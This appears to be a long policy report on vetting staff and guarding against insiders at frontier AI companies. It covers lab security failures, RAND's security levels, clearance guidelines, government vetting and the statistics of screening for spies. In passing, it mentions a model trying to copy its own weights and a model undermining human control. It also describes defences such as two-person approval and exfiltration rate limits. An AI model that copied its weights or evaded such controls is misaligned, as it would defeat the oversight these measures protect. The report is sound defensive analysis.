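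Much less is public about the other four companies. Meta's Superintelligence Lab, which develops its most advanced models, has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to the unnamed source in the Financial Times report. The fullest picture of Google's controls comes from the Ding prosecution. xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li suggests only that the company keeps security logs and reads them at least sometimes. Axios mentioned Microsoft's counter-espionage programme in 2024 but did not describe how Microsoft checks people for AI work.

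It is also unclear who checks the executives. A recruiter of security staff told Huxiu's writer that security teams have no veto over executives, who do as they like. A former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, estimated that 90% of companies ignore the risk of someone compromising an executive. The figure is an impression rather than a survey result, but executives know the company's plans, and few employees are in a position to question them.

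### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the bugging arrest had not surprised them. Five people familiar with the matter said some employees began warning managers about weak security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees also took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, publicly made a similar criticism, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

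The most concrete complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anyone who could open the store could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and disorder may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search all of it for whatever a thief wants. Three people also said that staff often altered the internal tools for testing new models, and that the company did not always check the changes for security problems.

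Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned of foreign infiltration in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with board members after that year's hack of the company. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information, and he called the dismissal a political decision.

OpenAI disputes much of this, saying that its most sensitive work sits in separate stores with strict access controls, that the shared store never held model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, described its recent actions as the security programme "doing its job". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the employees were mostly describing the past and the company the present. But in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who now leads the effort to secure internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's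 production engineers to security work, according to one unnamed person. This suggests that the critics had a point, since a company would be unlikely to move so many engineers to fix a problem it had already solved. The reassignment came before the arrest, so the recorder cannot have prompted it.

### Which insiders the companies expect to stop

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they expect from their models and what they will do about each. OpenAI writes in its framework, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that its safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misbehaving models. This is a goal, and the passage does not show whether OpenAI has met it. Delaney and colleagues also quote Google DeepMind's framework on risky internal uses of AI, but that passage concerns a model that might undermine human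 control, not a dishonest employee.

Anthropic is more candid about its limits. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, the company wrote that "sophisticated insiders" were outside the scope of ASL-3, the set of protections it then applied to its strongest models, because defending against them would take more security investment than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues take the phrase to include, for example, people who work with a foreign intelligence service. On that reading, the protections cover an employee who copies files for a new job, but not the trained agents or recruited researchers staff training warns about.

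Anthropic may have widened the scope since. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, notes that the company admitted in its risk report that month that after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. With that gap, the company probably could not reliably catch a careful insider backed by a government.

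The August report also described a failure involving people whom Anthropic had probably not hired itself. Companies depend on their vendors to vet such workers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at firms that label Anthropic's training data exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

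These disclosures make Anthropic look worse than companies that disclose less, though its rivals may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the amount of new information the company had published voluntarily.

Anthropic also wrote in the securities filing for its stock market launch that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It added that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies going public routinely list even unlikely risks, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes threats in this filing as remote as human extinction. The statement about false identities is more informative because Anthropic presents it as something that has already happened,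 though the company does not say there how many impostors applied or whether any were hired.

The law does not require companies to say more. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires their developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no minimum standard for its contents. A detailed public account of a company's defences would also help an insider plan around them, so the reports to regulators that Delaney and colleagues propose would be confidential.

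### How access limits stand in for trust

A need-to-know rule is strictest when a company closes every file by default and opens only those an employee's current job requires. Many companies instead give everyone access and then close off what seems dangerous. OpenAI's rule is that systems cannot reach outside networks without approval, so the person who wants a connection has to justify it.

Two-person approval covers the few employees who must have access to the most valuable material. For example, if one employee asks to copy a model's weights, a second has to agree before the system allows it. If one employee in 4,300 were a spy, a rate that would fit Coxon's estimate, only about one random pair in 18 million would consist of two spies. The real protection is weaker because a spy can choose a careless colleague to approve the request or invent a good reason for it, and an approver who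 sees fifty routine requests a day may stop reading them.

Limits on how fast data can leave a server work well for weights because the files are large. If a model fills one terabyte and its server can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the whole model would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't protect training methods, because a description of them can be short enough to email.

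Logging catches what the other measures miss, but only if somebody reviews the logs. According to Huxiu, investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic use three main tools. One collects logs from across the company in one place, another detects sensitive data leaving, and a third flags changes in each person's usual behaviour. The third doesn't rely on assumptions about a person's loyalty or origins, but it can also flag an honest employee who has just changed projects, so investigators have to ask questions before they accuse anyone.

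Access limits also contain outsiders who get into an employee's account. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees, and from there reached the shared code store. In October, another firm, Cathedral, attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel and customer records. Within twelve hours it had found salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the intrusion affected a limited set of systems and no weights or code. A foreign recruiter can use pay records to identify researchers who might feel underpaid.

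Delaney and colleagues want regulators to see headcounts of people with sensitive access, including those who can reach the weights of retired but still powerful models and those who can use versions with reduced safety filters. A regulator would learn more from these headcounts than from an assurance of strict vetting, because they show how many people the company has to judge correctly. Delaney and colleagues also want testers to play an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service.

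### The senators' letters

In late April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, asked for some of those numbers in near-identical letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They requested written answers to nine questions by 26 May. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) gives the full text.

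The senators first ask how each company vets people, detects insider threats and monitors those with privileged access. They ask how many people can reach model weights, and whether the company believes it can keep the weights from Chinese thieves. They ask how many Chinese nationals the company employs, how many of them have access to weights, and which roles, if any, it closes to them. The senators want to know whether the company would tell the government about a suspected theft, or about a model that tried to copy its own weights outside the company, and what help it would like from Congress.

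No company appears to have published its reply. Some may have replied privately, and a company that answered fully would have good reason not to publish its answer. On the question about closed roles, a company that admits to excluding Chinese nationals may give a plaintiff evidence, because the law bars refusing people work over their nationality, while a company that denies it risks looking careless to the senators.

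The senators' case has also weakened since April. They cited Ding's conviction and wrote that Chinese national policy had motivated him, but in August the judge threw out the espionage verdicts. They also relied on a 2025 report that China's intelligence service targets ethnic Chinese abroad and pressures people with family or money in China. Counting Chinese nationals is a poor measure of that danger, because it leaves out American citizens whose parents live in Shanghai and includes Chinese citizens with no family left in China.

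## Standards that match checks to access, and government vetting

People who write security standards base the depth of a check on how much damage someone in the job could do, whoever she is. The senators, by contrast, wanted to know how many Chinese nationals could reach each company's model weights. US government agencies already grade their own posts by potential damage, and they use the grade to decide how thoroughly to investigate the person who fills each post.

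A thorough check takes time and reveals debts, illnesses and family problems that most employers have no legitimate reason to know about. If a company ran one on all its staff, it would mostly intrude on the privacy of people who could do little harm.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weights sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each could probably stop. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking and spying agencies, and SL5 might stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND offers the levels as a yardstick for companies, not a formal standard.

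At the two lowest levels, measures aimed at staff consist mostly of training. New employees at SL1 learn about passwords and remote working. At SL2 the training becomes regular, and the security team sends staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them. RAND does not expect SL2 to stop insiders, and warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

Checks on people begin at SL3. The company runs a background check on every employee, and anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems goes through "extensive screening" every six months. RAND does not specify what this screening should include, and refers companies to guidance from CISA and other bodies. The company also trains staff to report worrying behaviour. A US Defense Department study of stolen information found that people had noticed something wrong before the arrest in almost 40% of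 the cases that ended in conviction.

SL3 also limits how many people need the closest checks. At most 20 may copy the weights, 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and 100 may run their own code on them through a server that releases very little data. If nobody belonged to two groups, that would be 170 people and 340 screenings a year, plus those for staff on other sensitive systems. A company of 5,000 that gave everyone access would need 10,000 screenings a year. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these limits. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

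For SL4, RAND borrows from the Personnel Reliability Program, which governs who may work with American nuclear weapons. Commanders keep assessing people's health and conduct after appointing them, and can suspend someone from the work during a family crisis, for example. RAND wants an equivalent for staff with direct access to weights, with some monitoring and, if possible, help from counter-espionage agencies. It also suggests occasional integrity tests. It concedes that nobody is sure how well these predict behaviour, but says some kinds deter misconduct.

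An SL4 company also vets its investors and others with influence over it, and tells staff how to report a suspected theft to the FBI if a senior official is involved. This would fill a gap, since few of the measures AI companies have described publicly deal with dishonest executives.

RAND lists no new background check at SL5, but it calls for protection equivalent to that of the government's most closely held secrets, which implies equivalent vetting. No one may handle the system alone, however trusted. The company gives guards and counter-espionage support to executives and people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten or extort. This is one of the few measures in any standard aimed at insiders who act under threat. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

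These recommendations rest on expert judgement, not on a comparison of companies that did and didn't follow them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to training methods. At the top two, they expect government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They accept that a company might choose a high level for its weights and a low one for its methods. The cost of vetting would push companies towards that choice, because far more people know the methods than can copy the weights. But access limits protect methods less well than weights, so keeping methods secret depends more on the people who know them, and a company that made this choice would vet those people less strictly.

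### The SL5 Standard's five tiers of staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what the checks should contain. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It has in mind an attacker that could put the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into a single operation. The standard is a preliminary draft, and the group expects to revise it heavily.

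The company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people in charge of the model weights. It reviews the ratings every year and whenever a job changes. Staff at all five levels fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for US clearance applicants. The government's form runs to more than a hundred pages and covers past addresses and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police records. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5 it also interviews the employee and people who know her. Unless the version for the lowest level is much shorter, even a receptionist would have to list her foreign contacts, which fits badly with matching the check to the job.

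Duties also increase with the level. Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. At SenL-3 they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at SenL-4 they must give notice of travel as well. Some restrictions at SenL-5 continue after the person leaves. Linwei Ding broke a promise of this kind at Google. Such promises mostly give a company grounds to act after it has learned of a breach some other way.

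The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Ding's case shows how much the interval can matter. If Google had rescreened him every 18 months from his first day, 13 May 2019, one check would have fallen on 13 May 2022, eight days before his first upload, and the next in November 2023, six months after the main series of uploads ended. At 13-month intervals, a check would have fallen in August 2022, in the middle of the copying. RAND's six-month schedule would have put one in November 2022, when he was in China. None of these checks would have found anything unless it covered outside business interests.

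Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the strongest practical imitation of government clearances that companies can manage alone, but say that stopping the attackers they describe may require government involvement. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff abroad to the same standard, and whether the monitoring is workable under privacy law in states such as California. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

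### The thirteen clearance guidelines

US officials who decide on security clearances judge the facts a check produces against thirteen guidelines, set out in a directive called SEAD-4 that took effect in 2017. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes them as the criteria for deciding who is eligible. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can resolve it.

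Foreign influence covers relatives, friends, property or business abroad that a foreign state could use to pressure someone. The concern depends on the country and on who the relative is, so a brother in a foreign security service is a far greater concern than a retired aunt. Strong ties to the United States count in the person's favour. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai would have to answer questions under this guideline.

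Foreign preference concerns what a person has done for another country, such as taking a post in its government or serving its interests against those of the United States. A second citizenship is not disqualifying in itself. An application to a foreign talent programme, like the one Ding made, could raise a concern under both foreign preference and outside activities.

Officials reviewing a person's finances look for unpaid debts, because someone short of money may be easier to bribe, and for wealth the person can't explain. A debt caused by divorce, illness or job loss counts for less if the person is trying to repay it. A check for unexplained wealth might have caught Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter, but only if it had covered money in a Lebanese account in his father's name.

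Officials then weigh the whole person, including how long ago something happened and whether it is likely to happen again. If a doubt remains, they must resolve it in favour of national security, which means against the applicant. An AI company that borrowed the guidelines would have to decide whether to adopt that rule too. Spies are rare, so most of the people the company turned away over a doubt would be innocent. It couldn't use all thirteen guidelines, because the law limits how private employers may use information about health and politics.

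*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, proposes that AI companies adapt SEAD-4 for their most sensitive jobs and use lighter checks for less sensitive ones. It covers foreign staff and makes vetting part of a technology control plan, a company's written rules on access to export-controlled technology. A company could apply the same method to everyone in a given job, which would be safer under discrimination law.

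### Four employees

The table applies the three schemes to four people at the same company. The SenL ratings for the first three people are estimates, because the SL5 Task Force gives the detailed definitions in a separate document.

| Employee | Damage her access allows | RAND at SL3 | Thiergart and colleagues | Just Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Could leak staff records or help a planted candidate | Background check and security training | SenL-1: questionnaire, confidentiality agreement, rescreening every 18 months | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
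| Product engineer | Could leak or spoil the code of a public app | The same as the recruiter | SenL-2: much the same as the recruiter | The same as the recruiter |
| Evaluator of unreleased models | Could misuse a model that lacks its safety filters, or leak what it can do | Extensive screening every six months, if the test system counts as sensitive | SenL-3 or SenL-4: foreign contacts reported, second jobs limited; at SenL-4, interviews as well | Review of travel, contacts and business ties in countries of concern |
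| Engineer who can move weights | Could give away the whole model | Extensive screening every six months; one of at most 20 people who can copy weights | SenL-5: interviews, rescreening every 13 months, closest monitoring, a second person present | Adapted SEAD-4, a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks |

All three schemes are strictest for engineers who can move model weights, but they differ on how often to rescreen them. Thiergart and colleagues plan for much stronger attackers than RAND does at SL3, yet would rescreen these engineers less than half as often, perhaps because they rely on monitoring between screenings, which they make heaviest at this level of access.

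Evaluators can do harm with an unfiltered model without stealing anything, even if they never touch the weights. For this reason, Just Security puts people who query unreleased models, or who test them for dangerous biological, chemical or hacking abilities, in the middle group. A company that considered only theft would group them with product engineers.

Job titles can also understate a person's access. At a company with a single shared code store, like the one former OpenAI staff described, a product engineer and hundreds of her colleagues would need the evaluator's check, or something close to it, under these principles. Splitting up the store would cost less and would not intrude on their private lives. The recruiter's rating may also be too low at a company that fears planted candidates, because she helps decide who gets an interview and can see pay records.

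### Who can get a security clearance

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh and colleagues, a person can get one only if her duties require classified information and a government agency sponsors her. She can't apply for a clearance herself, and her employer can't buy one for her.

Most AI staff fail the first condition. A commercial model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, but they are company property, not state secrets, so guarding them does not require classified information. A company with a defence contract can obtain clearances for staff who do the classified work, but the government must first approve the company itself, which includes examining its foreign owners and investors. The engineer in the table would qualify only if she worked on such a contract.

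The citizenship requirement rules out many of the rest. Ordinarily, only US citizens can hold a clearance, though the government sometimes gives a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to lower-level secrets. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens, who can hold clearances, and Americans who studied abroad, so the rule excludes a smaller share. Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan were permanent residents when they took material or allegedly did so, and neither could have held an ordinary clearance.

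OpenAI's advert for a senior investigator asks for a security clearance, which suits former intelligence staff who already have one from an earlier job. A clearance generally lapses after about two years without work that needs it, so it is a poor basis for vetting a company's researchers, most of whom have never worked for the government.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The US government may also help companies vet their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence on threats, joint tests of companies' defences, better protection for data centres and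 "assisting with personnel vetting".

Companies can decline a partnership, and the agencies can build one that leaves vetting out. The memorandum does not specify which staff an agency would help to vet, what it would check or what it would tell the company. It gives the agencies no new legal powers and no dedicated money. The Privacy Act restricts what the agencies may disclose about citizens and permanent residents without their consent, so a company would probably need its employees' permission to receive such information. The FBI, which leads counter-espionage inside the United States, received the memorandum but is not among the agencies told to build the partnerships.

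The deadline fell on 3 October 2026. The agencies did not have to publish their arrangements, so a company could already be receiving help with vetting without outsiders knowing. In a related case, Semafor reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic how to assess the cybersecurity risks of their strongest models, and did not plan to release the details.

Specialists outside government had wanted something similar. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, who listed vetting suited to sensitive AI work among the priorities for public and private cooperation. Vetting was not among the ten priorities they scored as most important, although partnerships between government and AI companies in general ranked sixth.

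### Arguments over government vetting

The best reason to involve the government is that it can search intelligence files, which a background-check firm can't. Those files may show that a defector has named the applicant or that a foreign service has been paying her. If American intelligence had been watching the communications of the Saudi royal in Alfozan's case, it might have seen the messages prosecutors describe.

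Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. One reason is that ICRAA, California's law on background reports, lets applicants request copies of many reports that outside firms write about them, so a spy could learn what the investigators knew. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

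A bare recommendation also protects the employee, because her manager would not learn about her brother's job or her debts and couldn't hold them against her when deciding on a promotion. A shared system would treat the same facts the same way at every company. Today, a person whom one security team turns away can apply to a rival that doesn't know about the rejection.

The same secrecy makes mistakes hard to find. A company that receives only a "no" can't tell whether it rests on a payment from a foreign intelligence service or on a confusion between two people with the same name. The company would have little reason to hire the applicant anyway, because if secrets later leaked, it would have to explain why it ignored the warning, so a voluntary recommendation would work much like a veto.

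People who are refused a clearance are entitled to a written explanation, as detailed as national security allows, and can reply and appeal to a panel. Courts seldom go further, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch decides who should hold one. Advice to a private company is not a clearance decision, so these protections would not automatically apply. The White House memorandum states that it creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government. An applicant who suspected that the advice was based on her ancestry might therefore have to sue the company, which might not know the reason for the advice.

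Government vetting of private companies' staff has a precedent in the United States. In the 1950s the government withdrew the clearance of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and senior executive at a private defence contractor, based on statements from informants he couldn't question. He lost his job and could not find similar work. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure, and the following year President Eisenhower ordered that contractors' staff should have hearings.

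Greene worked in an industry with many employers, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so one unfavourable recommendation, repeated at each of them, could end a researcher's career in the field. The government might also use this power against people who are not spies. According to a report cited by Just Security, administration officials considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A company that depends on those contracts may feel less free to refuse a partnership than the word "willing" implies.

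Government vetting gives critics of the government particular reason to worry. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The charges against him included his opposition to a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been flawed. AI researchers argue in public about weapons, surveillance and the pace of development, and some may keep quiet if they think officials will one day advise on their access. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in the memorandum, though its complaint is about the government's own use of AI, not vetting. None of this shows that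 officials would use AI vetting to punish critics, but it would be hard to tell if they did so without ever giving reasons for their decisions.

These objections grow with the number of jobs that the vetting covers. The case for vetting is much stronger for the 20 or so people who can copy a model's weights than for the thousands who can't, because the possible loss is large, the group is small, and a company can move a refused employee to other research without ending her career. Even for this small group, the government could give an unclassified summary of its reasons and let a panel outside the agency hear appeals. A summary would help a real agent a little by revealing some of what investigators know, but the clearance system already accepts that risk when it gives refused applicants as much explanation as security allows.

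## How well screening finds spies

Spies are rare, so even a good check flags far more innocent people than spies. In a hypothetical company with 5,000 staff, five of them spies, a check that flags 80% of spies and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag four spies and about 500 innocent employees. Only about 0.8% of the people flagged would be spies. The check would also miss one spy, who could then point to a clean result.

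The 0.8% depends on the base rate, which is how common spies are among the people checked, and on how much more often the check flags a spy than an innocent person. With one spy for every 999 innocent employees and a check that flags spies eight times as often (80% against 10%), the odds that a flagged person is a spy are 8 to 999. If a second check, run on the flagged people, also flags spies eight times as often, the odds rise to 64 to 999, or about 6%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of spies that a check flags and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, the share of flagged people who are spies is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

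| Checks failed in a row | People flagged | Spies among them | Share who are spies | Spies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 504 | 4 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Two | 53 | 3.2 | 6% | 1.8 |
| Three | 8 | 2.6 | 34% | 2.4 |

The decimals are averages over many such companies. Each extra check clears most of the remaining innocent people, but it also clears some spies, and after three checks the company has missed almost half of the spies. The figures assume that the checks make mistakes independently, but a questionnaire about relatives abroad and a database search for foreign ties would flag many of the same immigrants. An employee who failed both would be hardly more likely to be a spy than one who failed only one.

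A company that dismissed everyone the first check flagged would lose a tenth of its staff to remove four spies. If it dismissed only those who also failed a second check, it would remove about three spies and 50 innocent people. Even an employee who had failed three checks would probably be innocent.

A flag is more useful as a reason to delay or limit someone's access while an investigator looks into it. A flagged employee is still eight times as likely as the average colleague to be a spy, and one who is wrongly flagged loses a few weeks on one project, provided the company resolves the case and restores her access. This works best for small groups. Among the 170 people whom RAND's SL3 limits would allow near the model weights, the same check would wrongly flag about 17, few enough to interview. Spies may also be more common in this group, because foreign services have the most reason to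 recruit there. If one in 100 were a spy, about 7% of the people flagged by a single check would be spies.

Some checks still work well because they look for something more common or rarely make mistakes. In another invented example, 10,000 people apply for remote jobs and 100 of them are using someone else's identity, as the North Korean workers did. A check that compares each applicant in person with their documents might catch 90 of the impostors and wrongly stop one genuine applicant in 1,000. It would flag about 100 people, and 90 of them would be impostors. This shows why a company can reasonably turn someone away over a failed identity check but not over a vague sign of foreign influence.

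### The polygraph

The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily changes while a person answers questions. Federal law bars most private American employers from screening staff with it, but US agencies use it on people with access to secrets. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, contains the best-known calculation of how well such screening can work.

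The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee worked out the results for two thresholds for failing the test. A threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, so about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. A threshold high enough to pass nearly all the loyal employees fails only 39 of them, but eight of the ten spies also pass.

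Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a screening test when spies are rare. With the high threshold, the test correctly classifies more than 99.5% of the people who take it, but passing everyone without testing them would be correct for 99.9%.

The committee thought real screening could not reach 0.90. All 57 studies it drew on tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, usually a mock crime in a laboratory, where participants have little to lose. Researchers went on to ask the general questions used in screening in only four of the studies, and the committee found just one field study of real screening, which had flaws. General questions are harder to answer honestly. An employee asked whether she ever revealed secret information to an unauthorised person may remember a careless remark at a conference and be unsure of the answer. The committee concluded that the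 test could tell lies from truth about specific incidents at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", and that its accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower.

Two weaknesses of the polygraph matter especially to a company worried about foreign states. Some evidence suggests that truthful people react to the test much as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. An honest researcher from China who knows that her colleagues suspect her could fail for that reason. Agents may also learn to pass through training. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Cuban intelligence gave two American recruits, Marta Velazquez and Ana Montes, practice polygraphs in Cuba in 1985. Montes later became the top Cuba specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years.

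The polygraph also helped to catch Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine test in October 1995. Investigators then watched him and looked into his travel and finances, and he was in custody by the end of 1996. The CIA used the result much as the National Research Council later recommended, to start a detailed investigation and not to justify a dismissal. The council's committee pointed out that doctors can follow up a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, but that no such test exists for spies. It accepted that polygraphs probably deter some people and lead others to confess, largely because people believe in them, but warned that managers who trust them too much may relax other precautions.

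### What known spies had in common

Herbig's study for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related crimes between 1947 and 2015, including a few who fled or died before trial. When they began, 138 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. The government had therefore investigated about two-thirds of these people and decided to trust them.

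Known spies are a very small share of the people in positions of trust. DCSA (2025), the agency that does most of the government's vetting, counted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous checks. Only 37 people in Herbig's collection held a clearance and began to spy after 1989. Even if the same four million people had filled all the trusted posts throughout, that would be about one known spy in 110,000. Uncaught spies make the true rate higher. Jacob Coxon's guess about AI companies implies roughly one in 4,300, about 26 times the known government rate. A small group of companies with very valuable secrets could well attract more spies than the average government office, but nobody knows how many more. The lower the rate, the less likely a flagged person is to be a spy.

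Most known spies did not take their jobs in order to spy. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people arrested after November 1985 and convicted in US courts of taking Defense Department material. Nine had sought a particular job in order to steal, and the researchers found no evidence of this for the other 74. That is about 11%, compared with 6% in the British study that NPSA cites. Some of the nine may have been loyal when hired, because the researchers' example of this behaviour is refusing a promotion to keep access to secrets. The study used only public sources, so the 74 could include infiltrators who never admitted their plan.

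Herbig measures how long people spied but not how long they had worked before they started, though their ages give a hint. Of those who began after 1989, none was under 20, and about half were 40 or older. People in their forties or older have usually worked for many years, so a check on their first day would usually have come long before they began spying. Among the 207 spies whose route Herbig could establish, 120 had volunteered, often by walking into an embassy or telephoning it. A foreign intelligence service had recruited only 57, and relatives or friends had recruited the other 30. Volunteers have no handler for an investigator to find until they approach a foreign service.

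Money was the most common motive. It was a factor for 40 of the 79 people whose motives Jaros and colleagues could establish, while ideology was a factor for 25, revenge and career ambition for 13 each, and blackmail for five. In Herbig's larger collection, money became less dominant after 1989. It was the main motive for 37% of spies after that, and loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for 35%. This is partly because she counted more people convicted of breaking export law or acting as unregistered foreign agents among the later cases.

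### Warning signs and the missing comparison

Jaros and colleagues also compared what the 83 people had done before their arrest with the thirteen clearance guidelines. All 83 matched the guideline on handling protected information and 82 matched the one on personal conduct, because stealing secrets breaks both. By the time those signs appeared, the theft had usually begun. The guidelines that investigators could apply earlier matched far fewer people. Only 21 matched the guideline on finances, although money was the leading motive, and the researchers concluded that most of those who spied for money were greedy, not in debt. Twelve matched the guideline on alcohol and twelve matched the one on drugs.

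The guideline on foreign influence matched 64 of them, but the study covers only people who stole, so it cannot show how many loyal employees would also match. Without that number, nobody can tell how much suspicion a match should raise. In the invented company, this would be like knowing that the check flags 80% of spies but not whether it flags 10% or 70% of innocent people.

Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, an older government study, examined 148 Americans arrested for espionage between 1945 and 1998. At least 39% had foreign relatives, substantially more than among people with clearances in general, though the study gives no figure for that group. Foreign relatives were more common among spies recruited by a foreign service (21 of 30) than among volunteers (29 of 88). Yet in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from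 friendly countries. Having a foreign relative may simply be a sign that someone travels or speaks another language, which would make them easier for a foreign service to approach.

Having relatives abroad says little about who is a spy at a company with many immigrants. If half the staff have relatives abroad, an employee flagged for this is at most twice as likely to be a spy as the average employee, even if every spy has such relatives. In the invented company, the odds would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, and half the staff would be under suspicion.

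Events at work may be a better place to look. A setback such as a demotion, a refused leave request or the loss of a clearance helped push 20 of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues towards stealing. Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an essay for government security staff, that betrayals are usually triggered by a personal or professional crisis in someone who already has the opportunity, a motive and weak inhibitions, but that most people go through such crises at some point and recover. A missed promotion is therefore a poor reason to suspect anyone. It is still worth a manager handling the news decently and offering help, since little is lost if the person was never going to steal.

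Other people often noticed that something was wrong. In 23 of the 83 cases somebody reported it before the arrest, and in nine more somebody noticed but apparently told nobody. Twenty-one of the thieves had talked about the theft to someone other than an accomplice or handler, most often a friend or colleague. Herbig found that tips and surveillance made up about three-fifths of the known ways investigators detected spies. This supports training staff at AI companies to report what they see, though the collections cannot show how many honest people colleagues reported by mistake.

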